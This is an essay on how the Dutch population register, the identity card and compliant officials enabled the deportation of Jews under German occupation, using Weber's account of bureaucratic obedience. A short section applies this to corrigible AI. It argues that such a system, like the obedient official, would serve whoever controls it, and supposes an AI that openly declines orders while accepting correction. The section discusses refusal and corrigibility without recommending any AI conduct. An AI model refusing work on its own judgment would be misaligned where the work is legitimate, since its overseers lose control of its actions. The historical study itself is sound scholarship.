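# Obedient officials, population records and state persecution, and what they imply for AI that carries out government orders

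## Population records, officials and persecution

Governments keep population records to levy taxes, call up soldiers, allocate seats in parliament and run public health and welfare services. Some have used the same records to find people they meant to expel, intern or kill. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten documented cases of such use, or of official projects that risked it. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

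The Netherlands is the hardest of these cases to explain. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in 1941 the occupiers classed about 140,000 inhabitants as Jews. About 27 percent of them survived, compared with about 60 percent of some 66,000 Jews in Belgium and about 75 percent of some 320,000 in France, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). Roughly 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands died, and 80,000 from France, although France had more than twice as many Jews. Yet antisemitism was comparatively weak in the Netherlands, and Croes calls the low survival rate a mystery that historians have not yet solved.

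The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom put most weight on the administration, which had a thorough and efficient bureaucracy, an almost complete register of residents, and identity cards that were hard to forge. Croes objects that survival also varied widely within the country, so no easy national explanation is enough. Blom's view combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the occupiers learned from the records who was Jewish and where they lived, and the second is that officials kept those records and handed them over when told to.

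### What the records contain

A population register is an official record of every resident's name and current address. A local office updates it whenever somebody is born, marries, moves house or dies. A clerk can use it to find where a named person lives and, if it also records religion or ethnicity, to list everyone in a given group with their addresses. Shortly after the Second World War, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the register and the census.

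A census is a one-time count of the population, meant to produce statistics rather than to find individuals. Enumerators go door to door with a form, and the statistical office turns the forms into tables of how many people of a given age, trade or religion live in a given town. The forms usually include names, which the tables leave out. Until somebody destroys the forms or removes the names, they amount to a list of where everybody lived on one day, which becomes outdated as people move.

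The German census of 1939 recorded "race" as the Nuremberg Laws defined it. Officials sorted and counted the returns by machine, using punch cards. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, the Nazi government could use the totals to learn how many Jews lived in a particular city. The museum adds that this technology was missing from the less developed parts of occupied eastern Europe, where the great majority of Jews lived. Mass murder on the largest scale evidently did not depend on it. Records are more likely to have made a difference in western Europe, where the occupiers wanted to find people at their addresses and remove them while the rest of society kept functioning.

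A card index is a set of cards, one per person or household, sorted so that a clerk can find a named person. A population register may be a card index, as the Dutch one was. The order of the cards determines what the index is useful for. Alphabetical order suits a clerk who has a name and wants an address, but police who mean to clear a street need the cards sorted by address. Rounding up a whole group requires going through every card or building a separate index for that group, which meant months of copying before computers.

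Seltzer and Anderson argue that population registers are statisticians' concern, though statisticians sometimes claim that the registers are purely administrative. In many countries the statistical office set up or modernised the register, and its staff still understand how such a system works better than anyone else in government.

### Four kinds of help

Seltzer and Anderson distinguish four things that a persecuting government can get from the people who run its censuses and registers.

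*Macrodata* are counts for large areas, such as countries, provinces or big cities. They help with policy and propaganda but are of little use for planning a raid. By the 1937 Soviet census, Stalin apparently had other sources for the names of people he wanted to move or punish. He used the census mainly for totals, to judge how his policies, including forced migration, were going.

*Mesodata* are counts for areas small enough to guide field operations. The total for a village may be enough, but a large city requires counts by ward or block. In 1942, when the army was preparing to remove and intern Japanese Americans, the United States Census Bureau gave military authorities on the West Coast maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

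*Microdata* are records of named individuals. In 1884, the authorities on the San Carlos reservation, in what is now Arizona, took a complete census of the Apache and other inhabitants and gave each man a brass tag that he had to wear at all times. The tag's shape showed his tribe, a letter showed his band, and a number matched his name in a book. A 1901 memoir describes an officer tracking deer poachers who had a band line up, read the tags in silence and pulled the men he was after out of the line.

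*Expertise* means lending staff and their skills. Calvert Dedrick, one of the Census Bureau's most senior technical staff, worked in San Francisco from late February 1942 on the evacuation and internment of Japanese Americans.

Confidentiality laws usually cover only microdata, the records of individual people. An official can keep every name secret and still give the army what it needs by providing a map of blocks and a colleague who can read it. Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that when the Census Bureau gave such help, it broke the spirit of its promises to the public, if not the letter.

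### From record to arrest

Going from a population record to an arrest takes six steps: defining the group, registering its members, locating them, marking them, listing them, and summoning or seizing them. According to Croes, German authorities in the Netherlands wrote the definition and ordered the deportations, and Dutch officials did most of the work in between.

Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Reich commissioner who headed the German civil administration, set the definition. Early in January 1941 he ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register before 24 February. Those with three or more counted as fully Jewish. The test was based on descent, regardless of belief or practice, and a clerk could apply it from a form.

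The people concerned then registered themselves, 160,820 in all, and Croes knows of hardly anyone who refused. The occupiers classed 140,001 of those registered as Jews. Municipal officials copied the answers onto the population register cards and sent the forms to the state inspectorate of population registers in The Hague (the Inspectorate).

Locating people took little extra work because the Dutch had completed a comprehensive register before the invasion. Burgomasters (Dutch mayors) had to report any change in a registered person's status to the Inspectorate and to the Security Police (*Sicherheitspolizei*), the German force that organised arrests and deportations.

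Marking lets a stranger see who belongs to the group. The mark may be on the record, on the person's papers or on the person, as with the brass tags at San Carlos. Dutch municipalities held register cards marked with a "J", and Seltzer and Anderson think the identity cards tied to the registration greatly helped the police catch people.

Making the lists was the step that took the most work. The Inspectorate set out to produce two copies of a special card index of Jews, one of them for the *Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung*. This German office was nominally for Jewish emigration but in practice selected people for deportation. Twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the occupiers dealt with the Jewish population, helped with the cards. The job still took months, largely because 80,000 of the people to be listed were in Amsterdam.

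Rather than wait for the national index, the Security Police told municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish inhabitants, beginning in January 1941 with Overijssel, Zeeland and Zuid-Holland. They repeated the demand in 1942, and the last provinces got their instructions in June, a few weeks before the deportations to the death camps began. The German currency police in Gelderland and a local German commandant in the town of Middelharnis made the same demand on their own initiative, the commandant twice. The national index was the most ambitious piece of record-keeping in the whole process, but for some purposes it was dispensable, because an up-to-date municipal register and a clerk willing to copy from it were enough.

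Finally, the *Zentralstelle* chose who would go to Westerbork, a transit camp in the north-east, and from mid-July 1942 trains left Westerbork for the death camps. Dutch police helped. Once a person went into hiding, the address in the register was no longer much use, and the police and Dutch bounty hunters had to search for them. The British historian Bob Moore, whose figures Croes cites, estimates that 25,000 Jews hid and that the hunters caught about 10,000 of them.

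Population records can be used for persecution decades after they were created, and under a different government. In Rwanda, the Belgian colonial administration used its population register in the 1930s to help fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi. The register was still in use in April 1994, and the organisers of the genocide drew on it. A clerk who filled in the ethnic category in 1935 could hardly have foreseen that. A Dutch clerk who typed a second list of Jews in June 1942 had more reason to foresee how it would be used, though this doesn't establish how much he knew or guessed.

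### Weber's description of the official

Most of the Dutch work resembled civil servants' everyday tasks, such as copying forms, updating cards and answering requests from a higher office. In *Bureaucracy*, written a generation earlier, the German sociologist Max Weber described the profession and what makes it effective. Officials have fixed responsibilities set by rules and work within a clear hierarchy. They have specialist training, work full time, rely on written files, and apply general rules instead of granting favours. Weber thought this form of administration surpasses every other in speed, precision and continuity, much as a machine surpasses handwork.

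Officials of this type are loyal to the purposes of their office rather than to a person, as a vassal was. Weber, who died in 1920, concluded that the apparatus will therefore work for anybody who gains control of it. An enemy who has occupied the territory "merely needs to change the top officials", and the rest carry on. This closely fits the later occupation of the Netherlands. Weber also noted that Bismarck had made his ministers wholly dependent on him and was surprised, when he resigned, that they went on running their departments as if nothing much had happened.

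Weber thought the discipline of officials was more decisive than their files, however important the files were in practice. Followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying public documents. Weber called this naive, because the habit of obeying accustomed rules would outlast the documents. If he was right, destroying a register delays a persecution, possibly long enough to save many people, but officials who are still willing to obey can start compiling another. The repeated municipal lists of 1941 and 1942 give this only limited support, because the clerks had a good register to copy from each time.

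In *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture, Weber made this obedience a point of honour for the official. He argued that an official who thinks an order is wrong should say so but, if his superior insists, must carry it out conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber said this requires moral discipline and self-denial, without which the whole apparatus would fall to pieces.

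Weber's reason is that politicians and officials have different jobs. Politicians fight for a cause and bear a personal responsibility for what they do, which they may not pass on to others. Officials administer impartially, whoever has won. Weber argued that officials make bad political leaders because they have learned to carry out decisions and not to answer for them, and he thought Germany had suffered from this repeatedly. His position has considerable merit, because a civil service that carried out only the orders it agreed with could cancel the result of an election, and the public could not vote it out.

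However, the arrangement depends on a leader who is accountable for his orders. Seyss-Inquart answered to Hitler, and the Dutch could not remove him. Weber knew that an occupier could take over a working bureaucracy, but he treated this as a fact about how durable bureaucracies are. In his passage on the official's honour, he names no order so wrong that the official no longer has a duty to carry it out.

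It is also unclear how many of the officials in these cases were obeying in Weber's sense, that is, against their own judgment. Seltzer and Anderson compared the motives of senior statisticians and registrars in their twentieth-century cases, including J. L. Lentz, who ran the Dutch Inspectorate. Bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal seemed to them more decisive than ideology, patriotism or fear. They warn that the cases may not be representative, and motives are hard to determine from archives. But an official who sees a foreign occupation as a chance to build the register he has always wanted is doing more than Weber's duty requires, and a rule allowing officials to refuse would not have stopped him.

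### Corrigible AI systems

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, instruction and shutdown from those entitled to give them. It may object, but it does not deceive those in charge or work around their decisions. Many AI safety researchers want systems to be corrigible because nobody can yet verify that a system's values and judgment are sound, and people can still repair a faulty system if it accepts correction.

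A corrigible system that kept a population register would be much like Weber's official. It could object, but it would comply if its superiors insisted, so that the people who answer for a decision could have it carried out. It would also share the official's defect of working for whoever gains control. The word "entitled" may exclude a foreign occupier or the leader of a coup, but it does not obviously exclude a lawful government, and an elected government interned the Japanese Americans in 1942. Much also depends on how broadly "instruction" is interpreted. A Dutch clerk who openly declined to type a list and let his superior give the work to somebody else would have refused an order without resisting correction or dismissal. An AI system could in principle be built to do the same.

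## The Dutch population register and identity card

Dutch municipalities kept population registers from 1850, at first by household. According to the International Institute of Social History, each household had a double page listing its head first. Clerks recorded everyone's date and place of birth, sex, marital status, occupation and religion. Loose family cards later replaced the pages, and individual cards replaced the family cards in the late 1930s. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how much registration mattered to the murder of the Jews, dates the individual cards to 1938.

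H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistical office and headed the Inspectorate, created the system with Lentz, then his inspector. The law obliged residents to report changes, and all municipalities kept the cards under uniform rules. The cards still routinely recorded religion, and a Jewish resident's card stated whether he or she belonged to the Dutch or the Portuguese Israelite congregation. Individual cards were also easier to sort and mark than household pages, because a clerk could pull out or tag one family member's card.

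In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, published in a German statistical journal, Methorst and Lentz (1936) explained that they valued the population register because, unlike a census, it follows people continuously. It lists where they have lived, measures migration, and so permits "all kinds of research and investigations that may be desirable for many purposes". In wording that leaves those purposes open, they described the register as a collection of "paper people", each standing in for a real person so that the authorities could learn whatever they wanted about him.

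The example of Roza, an invented resident of The Hague, illustrates how the records worked together. She is an unmarried seamstress with four Jewish grandparents. In 1938 a municipal clerk fills in her population register card with her date of birth, address and religion, "Dutch Israelite". The clerk also records her neighbour's religion, Catholic, and the entry has no practical consequence for either woman.

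### The identity card

Before the invasion, Dutch people could choose whether to get and carry identity papers, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. An order of 17 October 1940 introduced a compulsory identity card for everyone aged 15 or over. Lentz designed the card, and K. J. Frederiks signed the order. Frederiks was the most senior official left at the Interior Ministry after the cabinet fled to Britain.

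The card had a photograph, a fingerprint and the holder's signature. Part of its background was printed in purple ink that disappeared under a quartz lamp, and acetone damaged the printed text, according to DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*. German experts thought it much harder to forge than their own card. The paper had three watermarks, according to the Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection's catalogue entry for *Dutch ID Card (Persoonsbewijs) of J. Horsman, Developed by J.L. Lentz* (1941).

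The card's links to other records were at least as important as its ink. Officials wrote each identity card's serial number and issue date on the holder's card in the population register, and Lentz set up a central registry of identity cards in The Hague. A policeman who doubted an identity card could have its number checked against either record.

Sources disagree about how well the system worked. According to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, forgery was almost impossible, and the only way around the system was to have a trustworthy civil servant enter a non-existent person in the central records and then make a matching card. But the National Holocaust Museum devoted half of an exhibition to Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who forged the cards for the Dutch resistance. She worked with blank documents, swapped photographs and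 altered details, and saved hundreds of people. Both accounts can be right, because a good forgery could get someone past a policeman in the street but not past one who looked up the number.

Municipalities began issuing the identity cards in April 1941, and from 1 January 1942 everyone had to carry one at all times. Frederiks had already told the Germans in October 1940 that the cards might be used instead of a separate registration of Jews.

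### The registration order of January 1941

The occupiers at first considered compiling a separate register of Jews, the *Judenprotokoll*, from the existing municipal registers. This would have required nothing from the Jews themselves. Lentz raised practical objections, which Tammes found in Lentz's own recollections. The cards showed only membership of a congregation, and tracing everybody's grandparents through older registers would take years. He also expected that the Security Police, who were to hold the new register, would lack the expertise to keep it in order. The Germans dropped the plan and made people register themselves.

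*Ondergang* (Presser, 1965), a history of the persecution of the Dutch Jews, traces the registration order through nine drafts. The earliest surviving draft, dated 30 August 1940, would have required everyone subject to registration to fix a placard to the geometrical centre of the outside of the front door. On 3 September, a colleague of its author objected that the draft covered people with only one Jewish grandparent. In his letter, translated by the German educational website Lernen aus der Geschichte, he pointed out that a German citizen could then register as a Jew in the Netherlands without counting as one in Germany. He also worried that thousands of people would queue outside Amsterdam's town hall before the clerks had any forms. The plan later dropped the placards but still covered people with one Jewish grandparent.

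Order 6/1941, dated 10 January 1941, treated a grandparent as "fully Jewish by race" if he or she had ever belonged to a Jewish congregation. The supposedly racial test therefore rested on religious membership two generations back, an oddity to which Presser thinks the Germans gave a good deal of thought. People with three or more Jewish grandparents counted as full Jews, as did people with two who belonged to a congregation themselves or had a Jewish spouse. Others with two Jewish grandparents counted as half-Jews, and those with one as quarter-Jews. People who failed to register faced up to five years in prison, confiscation of property, or both.

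The register's entry on religion could not settle a person's ancestry, but the burgomaster had to check each form against the resident's card as far as possible. Many people also assumed that the authorities could easily find the information elsewhere, in government files or in the congregations' own registers. Soon after the Dutch surrender, a Professor Posthumus had offered to make the records of Amsterdam's Jewish community disappear. According to Presser, the offer was flatly refused.

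A Dutch official proposed the way of marking the cards. In November 1940 a department head at the Interior Ministry asked why municipalities should compile a separate list of Jews when they could put tabs on the cards they already had. The tabs would show at a glance who was Jewish. Frederiks's implementing decree prescribed a black tab with white lettering, of a type approved by Lentz. It read "J" for a Jew, "B I" for a "bastard Jew" with two Jewish grandparents, and "B II" for one with a single Jewish grandparent. Officials later replaced the two B categories with "G I" and "G II".

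Roza has until 24 February to register. She answers the twenty questions on a form, writes that she has four Jewish grandparents, and pays a guilder for a yellow certificate. The clerk compares her answers with her 1938 card, marks the form "J" and fixes a tab to the card so that clerks can find it among the others. When she collects her identity card that summer, it has a "J" stamped on it twice in black ink, so a policeman who checks it on a tram can see that she is registered as Jewish. Hanns Rauter, who is in charge of the German police in the Netherlands, ordered the stamp.

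### The central card catalogues

Lentz's staff at the Inspectorate checked the municipalities' forms. Their standard reply sheet listed eleven possible faults, the most common being a missing initial from the burgomaster. In the surviving correspondence, 526 municipalities sent in forms and 324 received corrections. Lentz told 83 to supply or correct the classification on at least one form, and all complied promptly.

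By early May 1941 all but twelve of the country's 1,050 municipalities had reported. Tammes finds little sign of deliberate delay. Many residents had handed in their forms at the last moment, certificates had arrived late, and some town halls had missed the instructions because they didn't subscribe to the official gazette or hadn't read it properly. In August Lentz was still writing to burgomasters about missing forms (Lentz 1941, *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities in Neth*).

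Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, received the count he wanted. On 27 August 1941 the central register held 160,820 people, of whom 140,552 were classed as Jews, 14,549 as half-Jews and 5,719 as quarter-Jews. The Inspectorate's published figures for 1 October were slightly different, with 140,001 full Jews and 20,885 people in the other two categories. Historians often quote the August total alongside the October figure for full Jews. The August total was well below the 200,000 to 250,000 that officials had expected. Lentz blamed the estimate, which had allowed too little for an ageing Jewish population and relied on guesswork about immigrants and people of mixed descent.

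The Inspectorate made one of its two card catalogues for the *Zentralstelle*, which, according to Tammes, had the personal details from October 1941. In his report on the August count, Wimmer called the central register "a tool and a central information point" for the administration, police and courts, and urged them all to use it. He added that its close link with the population registers ensured it would receive changes of address quickly.

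Wimmer was probably too confident about the addresses. Burgomasters had to send the Inspectorate any new or amended registrations, but Tammes could not establish whether this included changes of address. Some regions reported those directly to the Security Police instead. In Friesland, from August 1941, burgomasters had 24 hours to do so. Only the municipal register was certain to have a person's latest official address, and the Germans went back to it in 1942.

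### Punch cards and the dot map

Lentz rented a Hollerith punch-card machine, which the Inspectorate used to process and count the registration forms. On 14 June 1941 the Inspectorate told the Germans that it would start sorting "very soon" and asked whether there were any questions they especially wanted answered first. The work led to a volume of statistics on the Jewish population, published in 1942. In February 1943 a German official in Amsterdam, quoted by Presser, said the Dutch state should pay for what he called the sorting of the Jews, because it would have fewer expenses once they were gone.

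These were mainly aggregate figures, useful to planners. An overview by Lernen aus der Geschichte notes that the registration total of 160,800 appears in the protocol of the Wannsee Conference, the January 1942 meeting where German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Tammes, however, traces the summonses to addresses in the population registers. The *Zentralstelle* could read those addresses from typed cards and lists, so it did not need a machine to send a letter to one person.

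Machine counting also could not correct wrong answers on the form. The published statistics listed 18,886 full Jews with non-Jewish spouses, a group the Germans exempted from deportation in 1942. The Inspectorate considered the number unreliable because people had often misunderstood the questions about marriage. In September 1942 Lentz had the mayors collect new declarations, and by the end of November only about 9,500 people had made one. More people applied later, and officials turned some applicants away, but Tammes still puts the true number at little more than half of the first count.

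In May 1941, Amsterdam's statistical office made a map by hand with one dot for every ten Jews, based on a count of 85,897 in the population register. According to Design Museum Den Bosch's *Mapping Modernity*, this map and twelve others were central to discussions about turning the city's Jewish neighbourhoods into a ghetto, a plan that the authorities pursued half-heartedly and never completed. Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live* says that the city gave the map to the occupiers and calls this "unambiguous official collaboration".

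In Seltzer and Anderson's terms, the dot map was mesodata. It could help in deciding which streets to close off, but it contained no names, so a raid based on it alone would have required checking papers at every door. The stamped identity card made such checks easy. To summon people individually, the Germans still needed a name and a current address.

### From the register to the summons

In January 1942 Roza gets the German permit that Jews have needed since October to move house, and she moves in with her sister across The Hague. The clerk enters the new address on her register card. The form Roza filled in eleven months earlier still shows the old address, and so does the card a typist made from it for the *Zentralstelle*.

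The Security Police solved this problem by demanding lists from municipalities. In Zuid-Holland, Roza's province, the instruction came in May 1942. Municipalities had to compile an alphabetical list, in German, of Jewish residents and their exact addresses, and five copies had to reach the *Zentralstelle* by 15 July. A municipal clerk goes through the register, picks out the cards with a "J" tab and copies Roza's new address onto the list. Some weeks later, a summons to report for transport arrives in Roza's letterbox.

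The authorities learned Roza's identity and religion from the 1938 card, and the 1941 form added information about her grandparents. The tab made her card easy to find. The office that selected people for deportation got her details from the central catalogue, and the 1942 list updated her address. The punch cards were used to count her but did not affect the delivery of the letter.

If Roza ignores the summons, the police can use the same address to fetch her. Croes reports that about half of those summoned in Amsterdam from September 1942 onwards failed to appear, even though the threatened punishment was Mauthausen, a concentration camp known to mean death. If she goes into hiding before the police arrive, she cannot safely go out with her own identity card. She needs a false one, which a check against the registers will expose.

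### Attacks on the records

Presser remarks that nobody was yet throwing card trays into the canals in 1941, though a young woman he knew in the resistance did so a couple of years later. On 27 March 1943, a resistance group that included the artists Willem Arondéus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam population registry disguised as policemen. They overpowered the guards without killing them, pulled cards from the drawers and set off explosives. By the usual estimate, the fire and the water used to put it out ruined about 15 percent of the records. The central records in The Hague were untouched. The Germans caught most of the group and shot twelve men that July, including Arondéus.

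Those records were in Kleykamp, the building that housed the Inspectorate's offices. On 11 April 1944 the Royal Air Force bombed it during working hours. The raid killed about sixty people, most of them staff. According to Tammes, it also destroyed most of the original registration forms, while Lentz's correspondence with the burgomasters survived.

By the time of the attack in Amsterdam, trains had been leaving Westerbork for more than eight months. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, whose work Croes discusses, date the formation of resistance organisations to around May 1943, when most of the Jews who would die had already been killed. In 1941, when the forms were still arriving in The Hague, few people saw any reason to burn a register, and the Jews who filled in the forms did not know what the Germans intended.

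The records became a danger to many more people in 1943, when the Germans stepped up labour conscription and between 200,000 and 300,000 Dutch men went into hiding to avoid it. The last large round-up of Jews took place on 29 September 1943, more than six months before the bombing of Kleykamp. Destroying the central records came too late to help those whom the *Zentralstelle* had already summoned, but it could still help people living on false papers, including Jews, by making their cards harder to check.

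Croes writes that after the liberation the Dutch government destroyed the original registration material, including the forms that municipalities had sent to the Inspectorate, apparently because it wanted nothing incriminating in the archives. Tammes attributes the loss of most of the forms to the bombs, so the government may have destroyed only what was left. At the end of April 1946 it told the municipalities to send in the register cards marked with a "J" so that these could be destroyed too.

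A few records remain. One card, which the Inspectorate made out in August 1941 for a Utrecht professor named J. J. Cohen, still has its blue "J" tab and the stamped word "invalid", according to the archival description of EHRI's *Kartotheekkaart van de Rijksinspectie van de bevolkingsregisters te 's Gravenhage* (1941). Many municipalities also kept copies of the lists they made for the Security Police. Croes and Tammes later used them to work out who had survived.

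## The Dutch officials who carried out the orders

When the cabinet fled to Britain in May 1940, the secretaries-general stayed behind to run the ministries. These career civil servants were the permanent heads of their departments, and each had answered to a minister. They now took instructions from Seyss-Inquart's German administration and passed them on to the burgomasters and the police.

The secretaries-general met as a college to agree on a common position towards the Germans, according to Nationaal Archief's *College Secretarissen-Generaal*. They disagreed about whose authority they were exercising. One believed he was standing in for his minister in London, while another thought the occupation had temporarily turned Dutch officials into German ones. They declared themselves willing to cooperate with the occupiers as loyally as possible, Bakker notes in *Boekhouders van de Holocaust*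 ("Bookkeepers of the Holocaust"), a study of the officials' part in the persecution. However, they turned down Seyss-Inquart's invitation to lunch after his installation.

Seyss-Inquart told Hitler that Dutch officials were troublesome and needed a great deal of negotiation, but that their refusals were not final and they did what one wanted in the end. He added that they liked to cover themselves. Frederiks, the secretary-general for the Interior, recommended that officials who disagreed with an order do this by referring to their superior. Responsibility then passed up to Frederiks, who could refer to the Germans. It never reached the accountable politician on whom Weber's scheme depended.

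### The 1937 instructions

In May 1937 the cabinet adopted instructions for officials in case of an occupation, the *Aanwijzingen*, based on the Hague Regulations, the international rules that limit what an occupying army may do. The document was secret (Bakker, 2020, *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*). The government sent it to the ministries, the provincial commissioners and the burgomasters before the war, but most of them put it away and first read it, with some surprise, after the surrender.

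Under Article 1, officials were to stay at their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as they could, unless staying would benefit the enemy much more than the population. Article 7 restated the Hague Regulations' ban on murder and plunder and their requirement that an occupier respect religious convictions. Article 20 stated that any fairly large clearance of residents that amounted to deportation was forbidden, whether it was meant to punish them, put pressure on them or make them work elsewhere.

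After the war, officials often said that the instructions had not covered anti-Jewish measures. Bakker rejects this excuse because the instructions protected the whole population. His argument is persuasive about the deportations, because Article 20 mentions people sent away to work. Even an official who believed that the trains went to labour camps therefore had reason to see that the instructions applied.

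The articles are less clear about registration. None of those Bakker quotes mentions counting people or marking their cards, and the secretaries-general thought an occupier was entitled to impose registration. Under Article 1, officials also had to weigh the overall effects of staying in their posts. A burgomaster who kept a town fed and policed could tell himself that, on balance, he should stay, even if he also had to supply a list of its Jewish residents.

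Clear guidance came only in 1943, when three dismissed senior officials in the occupied Netherlands wrote a commentary on the instructions. The commentary expressly forbade any help with the persecution of the Jews. The prime minister in exile, P. S. Gerbrandy, endorsed it on the radio on 2 October, three days after the last large round-up.

### The declaration of descent

On 6 October 1940 everyone in public service received a form, sent on behalf of the secretaries-general. According to DBNL's *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*, officials had to state whether they or their spouses were Jewish, and those who were had to name their parents and grandparents and give their income and assets. By the end of the month the answers had identified 2,535 Jews in government service.

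More than 200,000 officials received this "Aryan declaration", and fewer than ten refused to sign, according to *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* (Bakker, 2020). A non-Jewish official who signed was only stating a fact about himself. But he had some warning of how the answers would be used, because a week earlier the Interior Ministry had announced that the Germans had forbidden the appointment or promotion of Jewish officials. So few officials refused that it is hard to tell what consequences they would have faced for refusing. A mass refusal would have forced the Germans to identify Jewish officials some other way, perhaps from the population register.

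At the end of November all the Jewish officials, including teachers, policemen and court staff, lost their posts. Anne Frank House's *Jewish civil servants are dismissed* explains that their superiors knew from the declarations whom to dismiss. Presser, who taught at a grammar school in Amsterdam, thought that he and his Jewish colleagues had first discussed the possibility of dismissal around the summer holidays, when they had heard only rumours.

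Open protest began only with the dismissals, when it was too late to withhold the information. On 26 November Rudolph Cleveringa, a law professor at Leiden, gave a speech against the removal of his Jewish colleagues. The Germans arrested him, but he survived the war. Another professor who protested, B. M. Telders, died in a concentration camp shortly before the liberation. Seyss-Inquart also dismissed L. Visser, the president of the Supreme Court. Visser's colleague J. Donner, who had filled in the declaration, objected after the war when the Dutch government tried to interfere with the court.

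### Registration and the lists

Bakker found no recorded protest by officials against the registration of 1941. Some surviving forms indicate that clerks changed people's answers. A Jewish orphanage in Amsterdam registered a twelve-year-old German boy named Hans and typed "unknown" for both his membership of a congregation and his number of Jewish grandparents. Somebody at the municipality crossed out both answers in thick black pencil and recorded him as a member with four Jewish grandparents. Register cards recorded religion but not ancestry, so the clerk had either traced the grandparents elsewhere or guessed. In February 1943 the Germans deported Hans to Sobibor with the other boys from the orphanage.

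On several other forms, clerks changed two Jewish grandparents to four. One form was for a five-year-old named Izaäk. Even with two Jewish grandparents, he already counted as a full Jew under the January order because he belonged to a Jewish congregation, though Bakker argues that the correction turned him from a half-Jew into a full Jew and so exposed him to deportation. The correction may have mattered more for sixteen-year-old Francina Meijer. Her father had signed a form that gave her two Jewish grandparents, and Bakker mentions no congregation in her case.

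The secretaries-general made a more deliberate choice in March 1941, according to their minutes. The Germans required the reporting of mentally disabled Jewish children, and several Christian children's homes objected. A child protection association had complained earlier, and the acting head of the Justice Ministry had tried and failed to get Lentz to keep the information out of the registers. The secretaries-general decided that they could do nothing about the requirement, but noted that they could exert some influence on the association if it still received a subsidy.

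In late February 1941, a strike against the first round-ups of Jews stopped much of Amsterdam. About 39 percent of the city's manual workers joined it, but only 7 percent of its officials did. The department that included the population register had one striker, a contractor, and the registration continued.

Burgomasters were responsible for the lists that municipalities handed over in 1941 and 1942. Their usual reason for staying was that somebody worse would replace them. *Trouw aan volk, vijand en vaderland*, a book about Dutch administrators in the war, says that anyone who resigned would probably be replaced by a member of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. This fear was realistic. In October 1941 the country had 151 National Socialist burgomasters, and during the occupation the Germans appointed their own burgomasters in the three largest cities.

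Whether an official prevented anything worse by staying depended on what he did with his post. L. Rasterhoff, a town clerk, used his to warn people, steal official stamps and intercept letters from informers. J. J. G. Boot, a burgomaster in the east of the country, encouraged policemen to warn residents before arrests. But a burgomaster who stayed and supplied an accurate list gave the *Zentralstelle* the same addresses as an NSB member would have. Frederiks advised every burgomaster to remain, but in 1941 J. A. H. J. S. Bruins Slot, the burgomaster of Adorp in Groningen, resigned because he concluded that staying would require him to help with unacceptable measures.

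### Arrests by Dutch police

Dutch policemen carried out most of the arrests for deportation. They took families from their homes, while the clerk who put a tab on Roza's card never had to see anyone taken away. Resistance was more common among the police than in the offices, but still rare.

In August 1942 Jan van den Oever, one of Amsterdam's 2,400 policemen, refused an order to fetch Jewish residents because he was convinced their lives were in danger. He received a dishonourable discharge. That November and December, police chiefs in Tiel and Velp, two village constables in charge of their posts and a senior policeman in Kampen also refused, and all five lost their jobs.

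Others were punished more severely for refusing. O. W. van der Wal, an inspector in Leiden, was arrested and later released after he refused to help empty the Jewish orphanage in March 1943. O. P. Rozemeijer, a policeman, died in Buchenwald after refusing orders. Four military policemen in Grootegast, in the north, were sent to the Vught concentration camp and then to camps in Germany, where two of them died.

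A policeman deciding whether to refuse in 1942 could not know which of these outcomes to expect. The danger was real, but the cases do not support the claim that refusal meant certain death.

In February 1943 six policemen in Utrecht told their chief, G. J. Kerlen, that they would refuse to fetch Jews for the German police. Kerlen threatened them with dismissal and gave the whole force until noon the next day to declare any objection. About 180 men objected. He then called them together and persuaded most to back down. Fifteen held out, so a count of only the final refusals would miss more than nine-tenths of the men who had objected. Most of the fifteen went into hiding at once. Two colleagues arrested one of them and handed him to the Security Police.

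Four Catholic inspectors in Rotterdam took their doubts to their bishop when they had to arrest about twenty-five Jews. He replied that in principle they must not make the arrests and should try to get out of the assignment. If that failed, and only about twenty-five people were involved, he said they could go ahead.

Bakker estimates that about 5 percent of policemen were dismissed or replaced, or went into hiding. A smaller share refused to arrest Jews. Hinke Piersma, whose study of police resistance he cites, distinguishes the very few who openly refused such arrests from those who did resistance work alongside their job and those who went into hiding. Some policemen quietly obstructed arrests by warning people or pretending that nobody was at home. Samuel Esmeijer, a police clerk, warned people before their arrest and later died in a shoot-out while trying to free fellow resistance members.

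### Lentz and professional zeal

Lentz did more than pass on orders. In November 1941 he told municipalities never to change anyone's "J" or "G" status without his written permission, according to Kenyon College, which holds a copy of the letter. He also asked them to report any changes they had already made without his knowledge, so a sympathetic clerk who had quietly altered a card had to either admit it or hide it from him. Lentz also adapted the population register to create a special registration of Roma and Sinti. After the attack on Amsterdam's registry in 1943, he personally took charge of putting it back in order.

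When the Germans praised the Inspectorate's work as exemplary in Europe, Lentz wrote to Hans Calmeyer, the German official who decided disputed cases of descent. He said he and his staff were delighted and would continue to do their duty with full devotion, under the Inspectorate's motto, "Population bookkeeping is service". In his text, Bakker dates the letter to 7 October 1942, almost three months after deportation trains began leaving Westerbork, but in his note he gives the year as 1941. If the earlier date is right, the letter is evidence that Lentz was proud of the registration, but not that he was satisfied with his work while the deportations were under way.

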